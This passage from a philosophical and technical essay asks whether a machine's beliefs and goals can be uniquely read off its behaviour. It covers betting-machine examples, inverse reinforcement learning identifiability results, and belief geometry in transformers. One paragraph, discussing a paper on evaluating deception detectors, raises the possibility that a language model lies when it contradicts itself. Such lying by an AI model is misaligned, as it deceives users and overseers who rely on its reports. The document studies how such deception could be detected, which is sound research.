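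However, the counterfactuals don't remove the interpretations that trouble the sceptic, because the self-copy interpretation gives the right next belief for every state and input. The observer's freedom here comes from inventing a hidden world, rather than from relabelling states as Putnam did with the rock. Requiring separate parts to match wouldn't help either, because the hidden copy can have the same parts as the machine.

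Chalmers's input record has a counterpart here that makes the ambiguity as great as it can be. Suppose a deterministic machine stores its complete sequence of inputs. An observer can give it any starting belief and any model:

1. Assign the chosen starting belief to the state with an empty record.
2. Assign to every other state the belief that Bayes' rule yields from the machine's recorded inputs and the outputs it would have produced. After a subjectively impossible input, choose any belief.
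3. Only one sequence of inputs leads to each state, so two sequences can never require different beliefs in the same state. The belief condition therefore holds.
4. Add the record itself to the hidden state, and let the machine be certain of it. Every machine state now has a different belief, so a constant reward satisfies the action condition.

After any sequence of inputs, an observer can interpret such a machine as expecting a plus with any probability. The difference machine allows less freedom because it doesn't record the full sequence. Different sequences can lead to the same value of k, and the observer must then ascribe the same beliefs to the machine after each of them.

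Chalmers accepts that one system can implement several automata, but he doesn't think this makes computational descriptions empty, because only a small fraction of systems implement any given complex automaton. A powerful computer running two complex AI programs might have two minds, in which case he would ascribe mental properties to the pair of system and automaton. Biehl and Virgo similarly define an agent as the pair of machine and POMDP. But Chalmers's two programs are separate processes in the computer, each with its own causal structure. The betting machine's 0.6 and 0.9 interpretations describe the same states producing the same outputs, so we have no comparable reason to say that it contains two agents.

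### Are the interpretations like temperature scales?

A natural defence is that the interpretations differ only in notation. Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations of a speaker to temperature scales. A thermometer that reads 20 in Celsius and one that reads 68 in Fahrenheit show the same temperature. If interpretations of a machine were related in this way, having many of them would be harmless.

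The unknown-bias and two-coin interpretations of the two-count machine give different probabilities for the same event, and no formula converts one into the other. At (103, 100), the unknown-bias interpretation gives the next plus a probability of 0.507, and the two-coin interpretation gives it 0.732. There can be no conversion formula because at (4, 1) the two-coin probability is still 0.732, but the unknown-bias probability is 0.800.

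The order of two states by strength of expectation can even differ between interpretations, whereas the order of two rooms by warmth is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. At (110, 100), the probability of a plus is 0.524 under the unknown-bias interpretation, which is lower than at (4, 1), but 0.750 under the two-coin interpretation, which is higher.

The defence works better for the difference machine. In its two-coin interpretations, the odds of the plus-favouring coin are c(p/(1 − p))ᵏ, so their logarithm is

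log c + k log(p/(1 − p)).

Choosing p sets the size of a unit and choosing c sets the zero point, as in a temperature scale. A defender could say that 77% and 99.9% confidence at k = 3 are the same state measured on two scales.

Wagers, however, give the logarithm of the odds a fixed unit. If the possible loss on a bet is halved, the bet becomes worth taking at half the odds. If the coin's bias is 0.6, each plus multiplies the odds by 1.5, so halving the loss is equivalent to about 1.7 extra pluses. If the bias is 0.9, each plus multiplies the odds by nine, so halving the loss is equivalent to only about 0.3 of a plus. This is why the two interpretations of the betting machine imply different choices when the loss is halved.

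A follower of Davidson can reply that the existing machine never faces the new wager, so it has no disposition that could make either answer correct. In a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote, Davidson says that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs is all there is to learn. On this view, there is no hidden fact about whether the machine's confidence is 77% or 99.9%, so its real beliefs and goals are only those that all its interpretations share.

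### What holds under every interpretation

We can count an ascription as true of a machine if it holds under all the machine's consistent interpretations, false if it holds under none, and neither true nor false otherwise. Some philosophers treat vague words similarly, holding that it is neither true nor false that a borderline case is bald.

Under this rule, we can't ascribe any preferences, because a constant reward fits every machine that has an interpretation. We can't ascribe expectations either if the machine is deterministic and has at least two inputs, because the self-copy interpretation lets the observer choose how likely each input is. We can't even say that such a machine is uncertain about the hidden state, because it is always certain of that state under the self-copy interpretation.

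Two of the constraints on beliefs described earlier do hold without exception:

- States with different outputs have different beliefs.
- If an input can take the machine from one state to several others, either the machine's belief gives that input a probability of zero or all the possible next states have the same belief.

The box bets on heads when the counts are level and on tails when tails is one ahead. So under every interpretation, the box's belief differs between these two states, though what the belief is about depends on the interpretation.

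We can't say even this much about two states in which the box makes the same bet. We can group the states by whether the box bets on heads or tails. A head keeps the box in the heads group, and a tail keeps it in the tails group, so the grouping passes the test for having an interpretation. Under that interpretation, the box has only two beliefs. It is certain of another head whenever it bets on heads, and certain of another tail whenever it bets on tails.

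The interpretations have more in common if each must treat every input as possible. Suppose the box had the same belief when heads was one ahead as when heads was two ahead. By Bayes' rule, the beliefs would still match after any further flips, and so would the bets. But after two tails, the box would bet on tails in the first case and on heads in the second, so the original beliefs must differ. In general, any two states that could respond differently to the same inputs must have different beliefs.

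Under the more permissive definition, the rule can also lead to an absurd conclusion. The lamp with ticks and shakes shows a different colour in each of its three states, so each state must have a different belief. A shake can lead to any of the three colours. If the lamp's belief allowed for a shake, all three states would need the same belief, which is impossible. So in every interpretation, the lamp is certain that the next input will be a tick. The rule therefore implies that the lamp really is certain of this, however often someone shakes it.

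### What a narrower class of interpretations shares

Interpretations have more in common when they are all about the same subject. Suppose the hidden world contains one of two coins, which never changes, and the inputs are independent flips of it. In every such interpretation of the difference machine, confidence in the coin more likely to give a plus never falls as k rises. That confidence always rises if the coins differ, neither has been ruled out, and both can land either way. Each plus then raises the logarithm of that coin's odds by an amount that is fixed within an interpretation. Interpretations can still differ in how confident they take the machine to be, and in which value of k leaves it undecided.

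The two-count machine allows any prior distribution over the coin's bias, but its fixed-coin interpretations also agree on something:

1. Let h be the coin's bias, and let E stand for an average under the machine's current belief. The probability of a plus is E[h].
2. The probability of two pluses in a row is E[h²], because the flips are independent once we know the bias.
3. After one plus, the probability of another is therefore E[h²]/E[h].
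4. The average of a square is never below the square of the average, so E[h²] is at least E[h]², and the new probability is at least E[h].

A plus therefore never lowers the machine's expectation of another plus, provided the first one was subjectively possible. At (103, 100), a plus raises the probability of another plus from 0.507 to 0.510 under the unknown-bias interpretation, and from 0.732 to 0.744 under the two-coin interpretation. The two interpretations ascribe different expectations to the machine, but a plus changes them in the same direction.

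If the hidden world can change, interpretations can differ on whether a plus raises or lowers the probability of another plus. An observer can interpret the difference machine as believing that whichever input is behind has a 3/4 chance of coming next, and that the two are equally likely when neither is behind. Under this interpretation, a plus that takes k from −1 to 0 lowers the probability of another plus from 3/4 to 1/2.

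The sceptic can object that we obtained these agreements by choosing the class of interpretations. We might reply that fixed coins are more natural than the alternatives, but naturalness is hard to define. Chalmers declined to dismiss Putnam's labels as unnatural because he doubted that there was an objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that could rule them out.

Even so, a conditional claim can be informative without a defence of the class. If the difference machine has beliefs about which of two different coins it is receiving flips from, and has ruled out neither, then pluses make it more confident in one of them. This follows from the machine's dynamics, and it isn't true of every machine. It fails for a counter with the states 0, 1 and 2, where a plus adds one but takes 2 back to 0. Three pluses return the counter to its starting state, so they must leave its odds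 on the coins unchanged. If both coins can land either way and the counter has ruled out neither, this is possible only if they are equally likely to give a plus, so the counter can't learn which coin it has from any number of flips.

The sceptic is therefore right that we learn little about a machine from the fact that it has some interpretation. But we learn more if it can be interpreted as learning about a fixed coin, because the three-state counter and many other machines can't be interpreted that way.

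### The bubble puzzle

Applying the rule to people threatens beliefs we would be reluctant to give up. *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) develops an argument that David Lewis sketched in 1984 against a version of his own theory of interpretation. On that version, a person's beliefs and desires are whatever makes their choices rational given their evidence, including the choices they would make in nearby situations.

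Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw, out of reach. He hits the near end so that the notes will fly up and he can catch them. Here are two explanations:

- Karl believes he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. He gives almost no credence to abnormal worlds and doesn't care which of them he might be in.
- Karl believes he lives in a world where things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in that world. He gives almost no credence to normal worlds and doesn't care which of them he might be in.

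Both explanations make it rational for Karl to hit the seesaw. The method seems to work for any choice, because the observer can find an abnormal copy of each normal situation and transfer Karl's beliefs and desires to it. The normal region, or bubble, only has to be large enough to contain everything that affects Karl's evidence and actions. If the correct interpretation were only what the two explanations share, Karl would have no beliefs about anything outside the bubble.

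Williams doesn't think that non-uniqueness alone refutes this kind of theory, because what we believe is plausibly somewhat indeterminate. He describes two ways to avoid the sceptical conclusion. A realist insists that people have beliefs about the wider world and looks for a further constraint to exclude the bubble interpretation. Lewis's constraint was to prefer contents built from natural properties. An idealist instead gives up the idea of a world independent of experience and holds that what we call external objects are constructed from experiences.

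Williams also finds that Lewis's original argument depends on a particular theory of practical rationality. The argument fails under the theory Lewis himself accepted, though Williams shows how to generalise it.

A bubble is easy to construct for a machine, because the definition of a POMDP already fixes what counts as rational. In the two-coin interpretation of the box, an observer can add a fixed fact to the hidden state, namely whether the world is normal or a bubble. Like the fact about life on the distant planet, it doesn't affect the flips, but it does affect the reward, which is the usual one in bubble worlds and zero in normal worlds. If the box starts certain that it is in a bubble world, Bayes' rule keeps it certain, and its bets remain optimal.

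Karl's interpreters have an advantage over the box's because Williams assumes that Karl's evidence and choices are already about something. An interpreter can start from the fact that Karl sees a cube three metres to his left. Every acceptable interpretation must respect such facts, which limits how much interpreters can disagree about Karl's immediate surroundings. The box's inputs are just two keys, and its definition doesn't specify what either key is about, so its interpreters can disagree about whether a coin is involved at all.

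## What further evidence would narrow the choice

An observer who knows a machine's update and output rules already knows how it responds to every sequence of inputs, so watching it for longer can't narrow the choice between interpretations. New evidence has to come from outside the machine. Those who accept that history can fix beliefs and goals could look at the machine's origin. An observer could also look at related machines, or at how a system adapts to other environments.

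### Related machines

The betting machine, which bets when k is 2 or more, may treat the coin's bias as 0.6 and losses as 2.2 times as important as gains, or the bias as 0.9 and losses as 20 times as important. Suppose its factory makes a whole range of such machines, each for a different size of loss. If the factory multiplies the loss by s, the new machine should bet when

c(p/(1 − p))ᵏ ≥ s · L/G,

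where c is the prior odds of the plus-favouring coin, p is its bias, and L/G is the original ratio of loss to gain. The value of k at which betting starts goes up by one each time the loss grows by a factor of p/(1 − p). That factor is 1.5 if p is 0.6, and 9 if p is 0.9. By comparing the machines, we can therefore find p, which we couldn't do with one machine.

We still can't separate the prior odds from the stakes, because halving both c and L/G leaves every bet in the range unchanged. To separate them, we would need a machine built for a bag with a known mix of coins, and we would have to assume that its prior odds match that mix.

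The comparison also assumes that all the machines share the same beliefs and values, which their dynamics do not guarantee. The self-copy interpretation still fits each machine separately, and under that interpretation we learn nothing about coins from the range.

### Several environments

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning infer a reward from an agent's behaviour, usually for an agent that can see the state of its environment. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the rewards that make a given policy π optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, they are the rewards R for which every action a satisfies

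(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here P_a contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a, P_π contains those under the policy, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the long-run value of each state, so the condition requires the policy to lead to next states at least as valuable, on average, as any other action would. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it. Ng and Russell call the large number of solutions "degeneracy", and suggest choosing a reward that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives, though this adds no evidence about which of the fitting rewards is correct.

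Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for more evidence by changing the agent's environment. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on one of the shortest paths. Moving the walls can show which is true. In another maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11 steps away, so an observer can also infer something about the relative values of x and y.

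If the experimenter can create any environment, Amin and Singh can find the whole reward to any desired precision, except for its unit and zero point:

1. Offer the agent a choice between staying in one state forever and moving to another. Many pairs can be compared in one environment, so a knockout tournament quickly finds the best state. A second tournament finds the worst.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads permanently to the best or the worst state.
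3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If this happens when the gamble has a 0.3 chance of leading to the best state, the state is worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best.

With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments, seven for each of the two tournaments and seven for the gambles. Even then, the observer can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent might happen to make the same choices.

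Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh also simulated mazes of 100 squares in which one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the rest had none. When the best method they tried used only one maze, its largest error in any square's reward still averaged more than 5.

### How a new environment exposes shaping

Potential shaping can reverse which state seems desirable without changing the best policy, but the shaped rewards may not suit another environment. Suppose an agent can see the state in Sondik's problem. With the corrected original rewards, its best policy is action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. The earlier shaped rewards, which favour state 1, give the same policy.

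Changing one probability, as in Hansen's version, so that action 1 keeps the world in state 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.2, would let us distinguish the original rewards from the shaped ones by a single choice in state 1. The agent should still choose action 2 with the original rewards but switch to action 1 with the shaped ones.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a general result for agents that also value some randomness in their choices. Such an agent takes better actions more often, so its choice frequencies show how much better they are, whereas the choices of an agent that always takes the best action show only which one is best. For example, if an agent with a weight of λ = 1 on randomness chooses one action three times as often as another, the long-run value of the first action is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1.

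For a single environment with transition probabilities T, the rewards that fit such an agent's policy π are

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where the observer may choose any number v(s) for each state. The last two terms are potential shaping with potential −v. In a problem with two states and two actions, the observer has four rewards to find but the policy supplies only two independent numbers, which leaves two free.

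A second environment can remove this freedom. Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward, but sufficiently different transition probabilities or discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. The unit is also fixed, because λ is known. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an exact test for "sufficiently different". With n states there are 2n unknowns, one value for each state in each environment. The equations that relate the two policies must have rank 2n − 1, which leaves only the constant free. Sondik's problem and Hansen's version pass this test if the agents can see the state.

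The result requires a reward that depends only on the present state and action. If the reward can also depend on the next state, the shaping term γΦ(h′) − Φ(h) adjusts automatically to new transition probabilities, so changing those probabilities cannot reveal the shaping, though changing the discount factor can.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) treats each source of data as a function of the reward. If two rewards yield the same data, no amount of data from that source can distinguish them. For example, if a locked door prevents an agent from entering a room, the agent's behaviour is compatible with any reward for entering. Ambiguity in the data carries over to everything we compute from the data, so a cleverer analysis can't remove it.

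The next table applies these results to an agent that sees the state, knows its environment and always acts optimally.

| Change to the reward | Can one environment reveal it? | Can several environments reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new unit or zero point | No | No |
| Replacing the reward with a constant | No | No |
| Shaping, written as a fixed reward for each state and action | No | Yes, if they differ enough |
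| Shaping, with part of the reward paid on arrival | No | Only if the discount factor changes |
| A different reward for an impossible move | No | Only if the move becomes possible |

Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity matters only if the remaining rewards lead to different results in the intended application. For the betting machine, the ambiguity matters to an engineer who wants to adapt the machine to a new wager.

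### Agents that may be wrong about their environment

These results assume that the agent knows the true transition probabilities and works out a new policy for each environment. A finished machine does neither, so we would learn more from a designer or a learning system that produced a new machine for each environment.

A POMDP interpretation also doesn't require the agent to be right about its environment, so the experiments narrow the choice much less. In Amin and Singh's gamble, suppose the agent is indifferent between a state and the gamble when the real chance of reaching the best state is 0.3. If the agent believes the chance is 0.6, the state it is comparing with the gamble is worth 0.6 to it. An observer who may choose the agent's beliefs separately in every environment can therefore change the attributed values to match.

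Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer about how an agent will act after its environment changes, if the agent is right about only the original environment. They assume that the agent maximises a known utility and has an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. They call such an agent "grounded".

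Bellot and colleagues give an example in which an AI system chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients naturally have level 1. Among these patients, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The system then has to treat people who take a second drug, which puts everybody's blood pressure at level 1. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that agree on all the training data but disagree about these people.

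| Situation | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training, under either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 1, and a system with the second will choose treatment 0. We can't tell from its past behaviour which model it has, but we can limit how strongly it prefers either treatment:

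1. The 40% of patients who already had level 1 are unaffected by the second drug. Treatment 1 helps all of them, which contributes 0.4 to its success rate, and treatment 0 helps half, which contributes 0.2.
2. The training data don't show how the other 60% respond at level 1. Each treatment might help none of them or all of them.
3. Treatment 1's success rate is therefore between 0.4 and 1, and treatment 0's is between 0.2 and 0.8.
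4. The difference, treatment 1 minus treatment 0, is between −0.4 and 0.8.

Because this range includes zero, the observer can't rule out either treatment. But suppose a share q of patients naturally had level 1, with the same success rates among them. Treatment 1 would then succeed at a rate of at least q, and treatment 0 at a rate of at most q/2 + 1 − q. If q were above two thirds, every grounded system would choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove that such bounds are exact for changes that fix a variable at a known value, which means that if the observer can't use them to rule out a decision, some model that fits the data makes that decision optimal.

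More information, such as knowing that the agent is grounded in several environments, can narrow the bounds, while weaker assumptions widen them. If the system's beliefs can differ slightly from the training probabilities, the lower bound in the example falls from −0.4 to −0.55. No decision can be ruled out if the system knows that the causes of some variable have changed but not how, or if we don't know how the utility we observe relates to the one the system pursues.

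Some of an agent's beliefs can't be inferred from its behaviour, even in the training environment. Suppose a decision gives a group of people an average utility of 0.7, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's behaviour is compatible with any belief, from 0 to 1, about what the same people's average would have been if they had belonged to a different group. Bellot and colleagues conclude that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an agent believes its decisions are fair in this sense.

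### Agents that accept many goals

An observer can learn more about beliefs if she can set the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues (2025) proved that it is possible to recover a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that can achieve a sufficiently wide range of goals. We can see why by offering an agent choices between goals. Suppose it can flip a coin 100 times and must first choose between these two:

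- get at most r pluses;
- get more than r pluses.

If this machine thinks the coin's bias is 0.6, it will switch from the second goal to the first as r rises past about 60. If it thinks the bias is 0.9, it will switch near 90. We can therefore infer its belief from where it switches, and more flips allow a more precise estimate. We can't do this with the betting machine because it has only one wager to accept or refuse.

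A general agent is in effect a family of machines, with an extra input that selects the goal. Its responses to all the goals are already part of its dynamics, so they aren't new evidence if we fully understand the machine. They help narrow the choice of interpretation because we assume that the extra input sets the goal. Without that assumption, a self-copy interpretation, which treats the instruction as another ordinary input, still fits if the agent is deterministic. The agent's choices also reveal only the beliefs that matter to the goals it can be given, so its beliefs about other facts remain undetermined.

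An instruction may change an agent's beliefs as well as its goal. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses this problem in language models. If a model contradicts what it said in another conversation, it may be lying, or the new prompt may have changed what it believes. Smith and colleagues think claims about such a model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and may be underdetermined.

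They suggest testing models in closely related situations, as one might test a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. If the dog keeps whining even when its owner is clearly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door. If it stops, it may be taking account of what its owner believes. Such tests can count against simple explanations, but the observer can't separate beliefs from goals without knowing which of them each change in the situation affects.

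### Reading beliefs from internal states

Researchers can also look for beliefs inside a trained network. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the networks behind most language models, to predict symbols from a known hidden Markov process. Such a process is like a POMDP without actions or rewards, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a visible symbol at each step.

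One of the processes Shai and colleagues studied has three hidden states, so a belief about it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Bayes' rule gives a point for every sequence of symbols, and these points form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the activations in the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer of the network adds to, and looked for a linear map from the activations to the triangle. The mapped activations closely matched the predicted fractal.

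This linear map is an approximate interpretation map. A linear map can't do the Bayesian calculations itself, so the result is evidence that the network has done most of them. A map complicated enough to do them could recover the right beliefs even from a network that only stored its whole input sequence. Since the network was trained only to predict, the map gives no evidence about goals.

But a successful map shows only that an interpretation fits, not that it is unique. Two imaginary worlds each have a coin that favours plus and a coin that favours minus. After every flip, somebody may swap the coin in use for the other.

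| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that each coin lands on the side it favours | 75% | 70% |
| Chance of a swap after the coin lands on that side | 10% | About 3.6% |
| Chance of a swap after it lands on the other side | 10% | 25% |
| Belief in the plus-favouring coin after one plus, starting from even odds | 70% | 75% |
| Probability of another plus | 60% | 60% |

The two worlds give every sequence of flips exactly the same probability. Starting from even odds, the belief that the plus-favouring coin is in use always satisfies

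first-world belief = 0.1 + 0.8 × second-world belief.

If a linear map recovers the belief under one interpretation from a network's activations, another linear map recovers the belief under the other equally well. Changing the activations to see how the predictions respond wouldn't distinguish the interpretations, because both make the same predictions. The researchers would know which world had produced the training data, but the other world could have produced the same data, and so the same network.
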